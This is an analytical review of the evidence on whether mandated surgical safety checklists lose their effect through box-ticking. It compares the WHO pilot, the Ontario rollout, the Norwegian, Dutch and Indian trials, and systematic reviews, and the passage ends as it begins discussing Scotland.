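# Mandated Surgical and Safety Checklists: Do Required Procedures Decay into Box-Ticking?

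## What is a safety checklist, and what counts as box-ticking?

A safety checklist is a short written list of steps that people confirm before they continue with a risky task. Airline pilots work through several on every flight, and since about 2009 surgical teams in thousands of hospitals have used similar lists for each operation. Most items are things the team already knows how to do. A checklist can help because busy people forget familiar steps, and because each team member can easily assume that someone else has done them.

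The best-known checklist in medicine is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization developed in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in eight hospitals in eight countries, where the share of surgical patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced. Health systems adopted the list quickly. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths in 101 of the province's hospitals before and after each one adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

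A popular explanation is that the ministry wanted a number, so staff filled in the form and stopped doing the checks it was meant to record, which turned the checklist into box-ticking. Airlines and nuclear plants also rely on required procedures, and some organisations now require a person to approve an AI system's output before anyone uses it. If required checks tend to become box-ticking, all of these safeguards are weaker than they look.

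### What the surgical team does

The WHO form has 19 items in three groups. The team stops to go through each group at a fixed point in the operation, and hospital staff usually call these pauses the sign in, the time out and the sign out.

- The sign in (seven items) comes before the anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, with at least a nurse and the anaesthetist present. They confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the patient's consent. They check that a working pulse oximeter, a sensor that tracks oxygen in the blood, is on the patient. They also ask whether the patient could lose more than half a litre of blood and, if so, whether fluids and intravenous lines are ready.
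- The time out (seven items) comes just before the first cut, and the surgeon has to be there too. Everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes any critical or unusual steps and estimates the length of the operation and the blood loss. Someone confirms that the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the last 60 minutes.
- The sign out (five items) comes before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, so that nothing stays behind in the patient, and reads the specimen labels aloud. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then go over their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

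WHO's implementation manual (2009) has a single coordinator run the checklist, often the circulating nurse, who does not handle the sterile instruments. The coordinator asks each question aloud to the person who should know the answer, and can stop the team from proceeding until the answer is satisfactory. WHO concedes that this may irritate colleagues. At the time out, the nurse might ask, "Does everyone agree that this is patient X, undergoing a right inguinal hernia repair?", and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse should each answer. Each pause should take no more than a minute.

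The checklist is designed to be spoken aloud. WHO expected it to work far less well as a purely written form, and its manual includes the line "The goal is not rote recitation". But WHO also expected experienced teams to make the checks a habit and call them out without prompting, and it supplied short answers for ordinary cases, such as "I have no special concern regarding this case" for an anaesthetist with nothing to report. WHO's *Patient safety* (2014) later advised reading from the list every time, because people who work from memory leave things out. So the designers wanted the procedure to become routine, but they also wanted people to keep thinking while they performed it. Much of the argument about box-ticking is over how strongly these two aims conflict.

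### How it could prevent harm

Haynes and colleagues described the mechanism as "most likely multifactorial". There are three main candidate mechanisms, and box-ticking would weaken some much more than others.

The simplest way a checklist can help is by catching a step the team has forgotten. Antibiotics are the usual example. They protect best against wound infection when the patient gets them in the hour before the incision, but surgical teams are inconsistent about this. At the time out, the coordinator asks whether the drug has been given. If it hasn't, the team gives it then, and if the dose is more than 60 minutes old, the team considers another. *The application of evidence-based measures to reduce surgical site infections* reports observations of orthopaedic operations in Sweden, where the list did work as a reminder, for instance when the nurse had forgotten the drug. But staff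 seldom told the surgeon when a dose was late, and surgeons who did hear of it generally went ahead anyway. The check therefore prevents an error only if staff answer honestly and someone is willing to delay the operation.

A checklist can also force a hospital to fix its routines. Three of the pilot hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent. That change needs little attention afterwards, so it would probably keep preventing infections even if the team later recited the list without thinking. This may be why WHO strongly discouraged hospitals from deleting an item merely because they could not yet manage it, since such items push a hospital to change. A hospital whose routines are already good has little to gain in this way.

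The checklist also requires team briefings. None of the eight pilot hospitals held formal ones before or after operations when the study began. A nurse who knows that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can prepare for it. Team members also introduce themselves because, according to WHO, someone who has already spoken once in the room is more likely to raise a concern later, which matters most for junior staff. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, treats this communication as an indirect route to better outcomes, through a better safety culture, and separates it from direct routes such as giving antibiotics on time. A rough way to tell the two apart is that punctual antibiotics should lower infections in particular, while better teamwork should lower complications of every kind.

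Communication is also the mechanism most vulnerable to box-ticking, because a briefing has no effect if nobody listens. Communication is hard to measure, too. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as the sponge count, but could not measure how faithfully teams carried out the introductions and briefings.

### Two forms of box-ticking

Box-ticking means recording a check as done when nobody did it, or when the people who did it paid too little attention to catch an error.

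*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* gives an example of each kind of box-ticking, drawn from fieldwork in British hospitals and at Mbile, a hospital in a low-income country. At Mbile, the researchers watched a nurse fill in the form alone during the procedure, based on what he thought had happened, and leave it on top of a cupboard. In the British hospitals, staff read the checks aloud in front of the team, but colleagues often carried on with other preparations during the time out, and some were distracted or dismissive. A check can also be useless if it is done late. In the operations observed for *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room*, the sign in mostly took place after the time out, and in most cases one nurse simply handed the form to another to complete.

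People can use a checklist inattentively even when they act in good faith. Catchpole (2015) warns that checklists may encourage "mindless" checking and automaticity, which means performing a familiar sequence without consciously thinking about it. Someone who has asked the same question a thousand times and always heard "yes" may stop listening to the answer.

Openly leaving out a check is different from box-ticking. WHO accepts that in an emergency a team may agree to operate without a pulse oximeter, and a form that records the omission is accurate. Box-ticking counts as decay only if the team once did the checks properly and later stopped. A team that never did them properly would fill in the forms the same way.

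The completed form does not show which of these cases occurred, because the people who perform the check also certify it. Alberta Health Services' *Safe Surgery Checklist User Manual* counts the checklist as complete when the surgical team determines that it has finished and documented all three sections. Ontario's measure is similar. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) explains that the coordinator decides whether the team completed the list, and the hospital reports completed lists as a share of all its operations. A tick is evidence of a real check only to the extent that teams tick less often when they have not done one.

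Even an observer in the room would struggle to tell whether some checklist items were done properly. An anaesthetist may report no special concerns in the same words whether they have thought hard about the patient or not at all. A missed sponge count or a late antibiotic, by contrast, leaves evidence that can be found afterwards.

Researchers therefore keep several measures apart:

- Documented compliance is the share of cases in which the record shows a completed checklist. Ontario's published figures are of this kind.
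- Observed compliance is the share of cases, or of single items, that an observer or a recording confirms. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, for example, researchers compared the electronic records of gynaecological operations with video of the same operations.
- Fidelity is how closely the performance matches the intended one, including who takes part and whether they attend. A time out that the surgeon spends on the phone could score full marks for observed compliance and poorly for fidelity.

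A mandate is a requirement from outside the team to use a procedure or to report its use. In England, NICE, the national body for clinical standards, expects teams to complete the WHO checklist for every adult operation (*Quality statement 6*). Implementation support is the help a team gets in using the procedure. WHO (2009) lists coaching, local champions, ongoing feedback and local adaptation among the factors behind success. A hospital can get a mandate, support or both.

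### How researchers measure the effect

The pilot was a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes before and after a change, with no group that went without it. Something else may also have changed during the study and affected the results. For example, deaths might already have been falling year by year because anaesthesia was improving. A change in outcomes that was already under way is called a secular trend. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this risk. The Ontario study has the same design, but a trend like this would more likely have made the checklist look good than hidden a benefit.

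An interrupted time series makes better use of earlier data by comparing the trend after a change with the trend those data would have predicted. For example, a health service might plot its surgical death rate for every quarter over ten years and check whether the trend changed when the checklist was introduced. The result can still be misleading if another reform started in the same quarter.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group receives the intervention, but in a random order. For example, five surgical departments might draw lots for the month in which each starts using a checklist. During the rollout, some departments have the checklist and others do not, so researchers can detect trends that would have occurred without it. The draw also prevents the keenest departments from all choosing to go first. Haynes and colleagues had rejected randomising by operating room within a hospital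 because habits would have spread between rooms. Randomising whole departments or hospitals reduces that problem.

The results usually come as an odds ratio. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, and the odds ratio divides the odds after the change by the odds before it. A value of 1 means no difference. For Ontario:

(0.65 / 99.35) ÷ (0.71 / 99.29) ≈ 0.91

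In Ontario, the odds of death were about 9% lower with the checklist. The same calculation for the pilot gives an odds ratio of about 0.53. Researchers report each estimate with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. Ontario's interval ran from 0.80 to 1.03. Because it includes 1, the result is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the checklist had no effect. How small an effect a study can reliably detect depends on its statistical power. Haynes and colleagues, for instance, chose a sample that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in complications.

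### Why a strong pilot might precede a weak rollout

One popular explanation is that Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist in name only. Atul Gawande is a surgeon whose team developed the checklist with WHO, and he co-wrote the pilot study. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he suspects that a government mandate changes little without a serious effort to change how teams work. He compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. Lucian Leape, a physician prominent in patient safety, made a similar complaint in an interview with PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency. He said Ontario told everybody to use the checklist without providing training and support. Both describe a procedure that never took hold, rather than one that decayed. Urbach and colleagues measured outcomes from three to six months after each hospital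 began, which is early for a good habit to have faded.

The pilot may also have overstated the checklist's effect, a possibility that Urbach and colleagues, in their 2014 commentary, say few of their critics considered. They point out that a halving of deaths exceeds the combined benefit of the checklist's component parts, and that earlier research put the share of avoidable surgical deaths far below one half. Many of the items had also been standard in North American hospitals for years. Studies that count only patients with a completed checklist overstate its benefit further, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, where more patients die, but this bias should not affect the pilot, which enrolled patients consecutively. The pilot is more exposed to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know they are being studied. The pilot's researchers found that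 having a data collector in the room did not account for the fall in complications, but every team still knew that its hospital was in a study. If the pilot's effect was inflated, even flawless checks in Ontario would have produced a modest result, and box-ticking would explain little of the difference between the two.

The Ontario study may have missed a real benefit. Gawande calls it underpowered because it had only three months of data before and three months after hospitals adopted the checklist, and about a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where almost nobody dies. Urbach and colleagues reply that more than 200,000 procedures were plenty. I think the study was large enough to detect a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

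Ontario's interval of 0.80 to 1.03 excludes a result close to the pilot's 0.53, so the checklist did not halve deaths there. It could still have cut deaths by a fifth, or about 14 in every 10,000 operations at Ontario's base rate. The width of the interval implies that the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of roughly 17%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks, observers should see this in the operating room, and outcomes should improve where hospitals get more support. If the pilot overstated the effect, the effect should be smaller in randomised trials. If the benefit is real but modest, it should appear in longer and larger series. The randomised trials come first, because the checklist's effect can't have decayed much if it was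 always small.

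## How good is the trial evidence that surgical checklists save lives?

The eight-hospital pilot set the standard that Ontario did not meet. Four later trials (two in Norway, one in the Netherlands and one in India) each avoid some of the pilot's weaknesses, but none avoids them all.

### What the pilot hospitals received

Between October 2007 and September 2008, Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. All the patients were at least 16 and had non-cardiac surgery. Deaths fell, and the share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Much of that drop came from wound infections, which fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Pneumonia rates did not improve.

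The hospitals received much more than a checklist. Each had to provide a local investigator to lead the project and win the administration's support. The researchers trained a full-time data collector at every site, and after the baseline phase they told the local investigator where the hospital was falling short. Local teams then taught the staff through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The lead researchers sent a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every hospital.

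The pilot ran in one to four operating rooms per hospital, although the hospital in Manila had 39 and the one in Auckland had 31. It tested the checklist in a few rooms, with close support, for a few months. Few people interpreted the results that narrowly at the time. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) quoted Donald Berwick, the head of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, who called the checklist "ready right now for adoption by every hospital that performs surgery". Gawande's team estimated that using it in every American operating room would save $15 billion to $25 billion a year.

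In the pilot, the fall in deaths was clear only in the poorer countries. At the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in high-income countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6% (P = 0.18), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Multiplying each high-income hospital's death rate by its number of patients gives roughly 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after. That is an odds ratio of about 0.6, with a confidence interval of very roughly 0.3 to 1.2, and Ontario's 0.91 is well inside that interval. So the pilot did not establish that a checklist would halve deaths in a rich health system. The two studies do conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the pilot's high-income hospitals (P < 0.001) but hardly changed in Ontario.

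### Do the results at each hospital fit the mechanism?

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps: an airway evaluation, a pulse oximeter, adequate intravenous access, antibiotics on time, spoken confirmation of the patient and site, and a sponge count. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But the hospitals that improved most on these steps did not have the largest falls in complications, as we would expect if the steps had caused those falls. The table gives percentages of patients before and after the checklist was introduced. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries.

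| Hospital | All six steps | Antibiotics on time | Wound infections | Any complication | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 98.1 → 96.9 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 11.6 → 7.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 56.9 → 76.9 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 7.8 → 6.3 | 1.1 → 0.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 83.8 → 87.7 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 13.5 → 9.7 | 0.8 → 1.4 |
| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 80.0 → 81.8 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
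| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 96.2 | 20.5 → 3.6 | 21.4 → 5.5 | 1.4 → 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 25.4 → 50.6 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 10.1 → 9.7 | 3.6 → 1.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 42.5 → 91.7 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 12.4 → 8.0 | 2.1 → 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 18.2 → 77.6 | 4.1 → 2.4 | 6.1 → 3.6 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

Hospital 1's staff already did all six steps for 94% of patients, and they did them no more often after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must explain the fall. The new briefings, which nobody could measure, and the Hawthorne effect are both plausible explanations. Chance may also have contributed, because 4.6% of the hospital's patients needed an unplanned second operation before the checklist, the joint highest rate among the eight hospitals, and a rate that is high partly by bad luck tends to fall on its own.

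At hospital 5 the mechanism is much easier to see, even though the six-step score stayed at zero. The score is all-or-nothing, and staff there almost never documented an airway evaluation (6.2% of patients before, none after). The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and staff went from never counting sponges to counting them in 92% of cases. Wound infections fell by 17 percentage points and complications as a whole by 16, so infections account for essentially all of the gain. The relative fall in infections, 82%, is large but within the 33% to 88% that Haynes and colleagues cite from earlier research on antibiotic timing. An easier mix of patients is unlikely to explain the gain, since urgent operations rose from 46% to 65% of the total.

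The same mechanism worked less well at hospital 6, where twice as many patients got their antibiotics on time but the infection rate stayed at 4.0%. Deaths there fell from about 18 to 8, the largest contribution to the pilot's overall fall (from about 58 to 31), although complications barely changed. The staff may have become better at rescuing patients who had complications, or the fall could be due to chance.

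To check whether one hospital was driving the result, Haynes and colleagues removed each in turn, and the effect stayed statistically significant every time. But the hospitals did not all improve for the same reason. Hospital 5's gain came largely from fixing its antibiotic routine, which box-ticking would do little to undermine. Hospital 1's gain, if it was real, came from something closer to attention or teamwork.

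### Was surgery getting safer anyway?

In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate with Haynes and Gawande, the surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick point to a possible long-term trend, since deaths after surgery had been declining for years.

Haynes and colleagues had anticipated this. They kept the study short and checked an American database of surgical outcomes, which showed no substantial change in deaths or complications during 2007. The proportions of urgent operations, day cases and general anaesthetics were also about the same in both phases. Their strongest point is that ordinary improvement does not cut complications by a third within a year. But a slower trend could still have contributed to the result, and outcomes were already improving at one of the eight hospitals, in Auckland. Moore and colleagues (2021), summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical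 Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), compared 9,475 patients there before the checklist with 10,589 after it. Patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital after the checklist was introduced, but outcomes had been improving since 2004, and deaths within 90 days did not change significantly.

Studies can detect a trend more directly by including comparison hospitals. De Vries and colleagues (2010) introduced the Dutch Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS) in six hospitals with high standards of care and collected similar data in five hospitals that did not use it. Among 3,760 patients before and 3,820 after SURPASS was introduced, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients, and the share of patients with at least one complication fell from 15.4% to 10.6%. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, the same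 figures as in the WHO pilot. Outcomes in the comparison hospitals did not change.

The SURPASS study is probably the best evidence that a checklist can save lives in a rich country, but it tested a different checklist from the WHO's. SURPASS covers care from admission to discharge, which *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes* (Jenkins, 2011) calls the entire surgical pathway, and it includes items on medication and postoperative instructions. More than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room, and the WHO list does not cover those errors. SURPASS took six to nine months to introduce, according to *Impact and Implementation of Simulation-Based Training for Safety*, whereas the WHO list took one to four weeks in the pilot. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, so the six that used SURPASS may have been readier to improve than the five that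 did not.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, with a random element, of the WHO checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. During the ten-month trial in 2009 and 2010, complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those with it.

Many kinds of complication became less common, as would be expected if teamwork improved. Respiratory complications fell from 6.4% to 3.2%, cardiac complications from 6.4% to 4.3%, and unplanned returns to the operating room from 1.7% to 0.6%. Wound infections, where the antibiotic item should help most, fell from 2.2% to 1.5%, but that change could be due to chance.

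Five specialties is a small number to randomise, however. In their review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) note that the groups with and without the checklist differed in specialty and type of anaesthetic. A higher proportion of the checklist group had emergency surgery, which should have made the checklist look worse.

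A second Norwegian trial shows how much results can depend on how researchers account for time. In *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020) added the SURPASS lists for before and after surgery to the WHO list, which was already mandatory in Norway. Three departments of one hospital started in turn, but the researchers lacked the time and resources to randomise the order. They compared 3,892 operations before the change with 5,117 after it.

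Complications rose from 14.7% to 16.5%, but after adjustment for time and patient differences, the odds of a complication were 27% lower with the new lists (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.54 to 0.98). This reversal is more plausible than it sounds, because neurosurgery's share of the operations rose from 16% to 37% as the departments switched to the lists, and complications also rose in 9,678 operations at units that never used the SURPASS lists. Storesund and colleagues suspect that doctors were recording complications more carefully because hospitals earn more for complicated cases. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on the model's estimate of the background trend, and would shrink if that trend were gentler. The model estimated that the background odds of a complication rose 23% a year in the three departments, compared with a 9% rise over time in the comparison units.

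### The operations that the Norwegian trial left out

The most damaging criticism of the 2015 Norwegian trial is that Haugen and colleagues excluded from the comparison the 25.6% of checklist-phase operations in which teams did not comply with the checklist. Urbach and Dimick object that this breaks the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers analyse every patient in the group the trial assigned, whether or not the treatment took place. The exclusion would make the checklist look more effective than it was if teams had skipped it mainly in emergencies, and de Jager and colleagues note that nobody investigated why the teams had not complied.

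If the excluded operations had the same complication rate as the control group, 19.9%, the true rate for the checklist phase would be about 13.7% instead of 11.5%, and the relative fall would be 31% instead of 42%. The benefit would disappear completely only if the excluded operations had a complication rate of about 44%, more than twice that of the control group. So the exclusion probably exaggerated the effect but is unlikely to have created all of it.

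Because the trial excluded the non-compliant operations, it estimated the checklist's effect when teams use it. A health ministry that mandates the checklist needs to know the average effect over all operations, including the quarter in which teams did not comply.

Storesund and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier trial, did run an intention-to-treat analysis, which produced their 27% reduction. They found this benefit even though teams completed all five preoperative lists in only 5.6% of operations. Adding lists may also have made staff less likely to complete the WHO list. They completed all three parts of it in 73% of operations before the new lists and 66% after, although the changing mix of departments may explain some of the drop.

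### Staff who knew they were being tested

Because surgical teams know when they are using a checklist, trials are open to the Hawthorne effect and to bias in how staff record complications.

The pilot's reassuring evidence about the Hawthorne effect comes from comparing the 37.5% of patients whose operations a data collector watched with the rest. Haynes and colleagues still concede that this effect is hard to separate from the checklist's own, partly because the checklist is meant to work by having colleagues hear each other confirm each step. Observation by colleagues continues after the researchers leave, but the excitement of taking part in a WHO project does not. If that excitement helped to produce the pilot's result, the benefit would fade afterwards and look like decay even if staff went on doing every check.

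Critics worry more about how complications were recorded. The pilot's data collectors found complications by reading charts and talking to clinical staff, and they knew which phase the hospital was in. Haynes and colleagues reply that collectors get better with practice and would have found more complications later, which would make the checklist look worse. This addresses the collectors' skill, but not how their expectations could have affected what they recorded. The 2015 Norwegian trial relied instead on diagnosis codes, which researchers' hopes are less likely to influence, but the hospitals' own doctors enter them. Storesund and colleagues did the most to address these problems. They checked each code against the patient's medical record, and the people who handled the data did not know which checklists a patient's team had used.

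The Indian trial is the only one of the five that randomised individual patients. Chaudhary and colleagues (2015), as reported by de Jager and colleagues, assigned 700 patients having gastrointestinal surgery at one hospital to an operation with or without the checklist. Patients did not know their group but the teams did, so staff who believed in the checklist could have exaggerated its benefit. The same hospital's staff treated both groups, so good habits could also have spread to patients without the checklist and hidden part of the benefit.

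Complications were so common in both groups that the share of patients affected differed little, at 52% without the checklist and 46% with it (P = 0.15). But serious complications fell from 0.33 to 0.23 per patient, and deaths fell from 10% to 5.7%.

This result is valuable because biased recording can distort deaths less than any other outcome, but it is fragile. With about 350 patients in each group, the percentages amount to 35 deaths in the control group and 20 in the checklist group. De Jager and colleagues print a P value of 0.004, but those counts give about 0.04, so the printed figure looks like an error. If three or four more patients in the checklist group had died, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

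### The checklist or the training?

All of these trials provided support along with the checklist. The 2015 Norwegian trial included a standardised lecture programme. Storesund and colleagues ran teaching sessions, offered individual coaching, appointed champions in each department and sent managers regular reports on compliance. They had also invited departments with committed managers and high use of the WHO checklist.

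One small American study, which both reviews include, offers some evidence on the effect of training alone. Bliss and colleagues (2012) gave surgical teams three one-hour training sessions and then introduced a checklist. Adverse events occurred in 23.6% of 2,079 earlier patients, 15.9% of 246 operations after training without the checklist, and 8.2% of 73 operations with both. On those figures, half of the improvement came before anyone used a checklist, but the study was not randomised and only six patients in the last group had adverse events.

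In the 2019 debate, Haynes and Gawande accept that critics may be unable to separate the checklist's effect from that of the programme around it, and that the teams which adopt it well are the ones with the capacity to improve. They reply that motivated teams still need a tool. Haugen and colleagues (2019) likewise treat the quality of implementation as the decisive factor. This is a reasonable defence of the checklist, but it makes the trials a poor guide to what a mandate would achieve. None of these trials tested what happens when a ministry orders hospitals to use the list and provides nothing else.

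Urbach and Dimick think hospitals should keep the checklist because it improves teamwork, involves nurses more and raises staff satisfaction. But they dispute the claim that it reduces deaths, because nobody has shown that any of its steps reduces surgical deaths when applied alone.

### Deaths, trial by trial

The evidence on deaths is most ambiguous in the 2015 Norwegian trial. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.15). In one of the two hospitals they fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, a drop too large to credit entirely to a checklist.

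| Trial | Design | Deaths without the new lists | Deaths with them | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight hospitals | Before-and-after | 1.5% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Haynes and colleagues, high-income hospitals | Before-and-after | 0.9% | 0.6% | No |
| De Vries and colleagues (SURPASS) | Before-and-after, with comparison hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | Yes |
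| Haugen and colleagues (2015) | Stepped-wedge, random order | 1.6% | 1.0% | No |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Individual patients randomised | 10% | 5.7% | Yes, narrowly |
| Storesund and colleagues (SURPASS added to the WHO list) | Stepped-wedge, order not random | 0.7% | 0.6% | No |

Deaths fell in every row, which would be unlikely if checklists did nothing. But the trials were too small to measure a modest effect. Storesund and colleagues calculated that they needed 3,641 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%. At Ontario's death rate of 0.71%, detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 50,000 patients in each group by the same calculation. The largest of these trials had about 5,000. Small trials that do reach statistical significance also tend to overstate the effect, because only a large difference can be significant in a small trial.

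### What the systematic reviews conclude

De Jager and colleagues found the evidence inconsistent. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that reported them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. Only 4 of the 25 studies had a concurrent comparison group. Studies with favourable results are also more likely to be published. The two randomised trials had consistent results for only one outcome, a significant fall in bleeding after surgery.

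The review also reports that deaths fell significantly in three of the four studies from developing countries and in none of the 13 from developed ones. This contrast is slightly overstated. De Jager and colleagues identify the pilot's hospital 1, where deaths fell from 1.0% to zero, as the one in Jordan, but Haynes and colleagues place it in a high-income country. The broader pattern still holds, because deaths did not fall significantly across the pilot's four high-income hospitals taken together. Higher death rates in poorer countries leave more room for improvement.

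Qaiser and colleagues are more favourable. They kept 13 studies and report that complications fell in nine out of ten and deaths in 12 out of 13. The figure for deaths is hard to reconcile with their own table, which gives no death rate for at least three of the 13. It also includes any fall, however small. Deaths rose in a Swiss study, so the 12 must include Ontario, where the fall was not statistically significant.

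Reddy, Bains and colleagues (2025) call the checklist's benefits proven in *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a narrative review of its use in poorer countries that did not include a systematic search. They cite pooled analyses with estimated reductions of 44% in complications and 23% in deaths. The reduction in deaths is about half the pilot's 47%. It is also just beyond the largest reduction within Ontario's confidence interval, one fifth, so on deaths the pooled estimate and the supposedly failed rollout are not far apart. But pooling cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share, so de Jager and colleagues declined to pool theirs.

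## What happened when whole health systems adopted the checklist?

The trials did not test large rollouts, but researchers have followed rollouts in Ontario, Scotland, South Carolina and Michigan. Surgical deaths fell by more than a third in Scotland, and by about a sixth in the South Carolina hospitals that finished a training programme. There was no clear change in Ontario or Michigan.

### What Ontario required

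Ontario introduced its checklist policy in two steps, according to *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016). In September 2009 the health ministry told hospitals to use a three-part checklist in every operating room, and the public-reporting rule followed in July 2010. Urbach and colleagues mention only the reporting rule. In January 2011 Accreditation Canada, which assesses hospitals against national standards, added the checklist to its required practices.

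The ministry did not require team training or set a standard method for introducing the checklist. Hospitals could consult a how-to guide from the Ontario Hospital Association and could change the checklist's wording. They had to report their compliance to the ministry, which published each hospital's figure in six-month blocks. Across the province, hospitals reported 92% compliance for April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that.

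In Urbach and colleagues' survey of Ontario hospitals, 97 of the 101 analysed said they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, so the common description of Ontario as a mandate without support is only partly right. But a hospital could have answered yes after one lecture or several months of coaching, so the figure is weak evidence of the quality of that support. Of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, only nine had customised it, while 79 used the Canadian Patient Safety Institute's version and four used WHO's.

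The reporting rule also came too late to explain every hospital's behaviour. Hospitals introduced the checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, 37 of them in April 2010. Any hospital that began before 2010 had finished its "after" period before public reporting started. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that early adopters were probably keener, so they tested whether these hospitals did better than those that started around or after April 2010, and found no substantial difference.

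### What the Ontario figures can show

Urbach and colleagues compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before the hospital adopted the checklist and the other starting three months after. They counted 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second, and about 61% of these were day cases.

At the earlier death rate, about 755 patients would have died in the second period. The odds ratio of 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) gives a best estimate of about 65 deaths prevented by the checklist, with an interval from about 150 fewer deaths to about 20 more. If that estimate were right, the checklist would be saving about 260 lives a year in one province.

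Supporters of the checklist make the same complaint about day surgery in general as about eye operations, but day cases had little influence on the odds ratio because inpatients accounted for roughly 94% of the deaths. Mortality fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients (P = 0.11 for each). The corresponding odds ratios are about 0.92 and 0.91, the same small fall as in the full group.

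Urbach and colleagues' 2014 commentary makes a weak argument against the checklist when it stresses that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. The median hospital did about 650 operations in each period, and at Ontario's death rate four or five of those patients would be expected to die. A hospital of that size couldn't have shown a significant fall even if the checklist had halved its deaths.

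Complications are a bigger problem for the checklist's defenders, because they are common enough to measure well. The share of patients with complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.90 to 1.03) is consistent with a fall of a tenth at most. Complications fell by nearly a third at the pilot's high-income hospitals. However, Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative data, and they accept that this method is worse than reading patients' charts and may have obscured a change. Some of their results do look like changes in recording. The odds of a complication after day surgery rose by a factor of 2.55, and a checklist seems unlikely to have done that much harm. Unplanned returns to the operating room, which are probably recorded more reliably, fell from 1.94% to 1.78% (P = 0.001).

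O'Leary and colleagues found no improvement in children either. They compared 14,458 operations in the year to September 2009 with 14,314 in the year from October 2010, at 116 Ontario hospitals. The share of children who died or had a complication within 30 days was 4.08% before and 4.12% after (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.90 to 1.14). Hospitals that adopted the checklist in April 2010, the most common month, had used it for six months before the second period began, which makes it harder to argue that researchers looked too early.

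The data on children can't show much about the checklist's effect on deaths, though, since only one child died in the two years combined. Some hospitals had also adopted the checklist before or during the first year, which would make the comparison less clear. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have little to prevent in a population with few serious complications. PSNet made a similar point about Ontario's adults, whose outcomes before the checklist were already comparable to those achieved with it in earlier studies.

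### Scotland's supported mandate

Scotland's results are evidence against the ceiling argument, because surgical deaths there started from almost the same level as Ontario's and then fell a long way. Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, and its hospitals introduced it between 2008 and 2010 through the Scottish Patient Safety Programme, a government effort to reduce hospital deaths.

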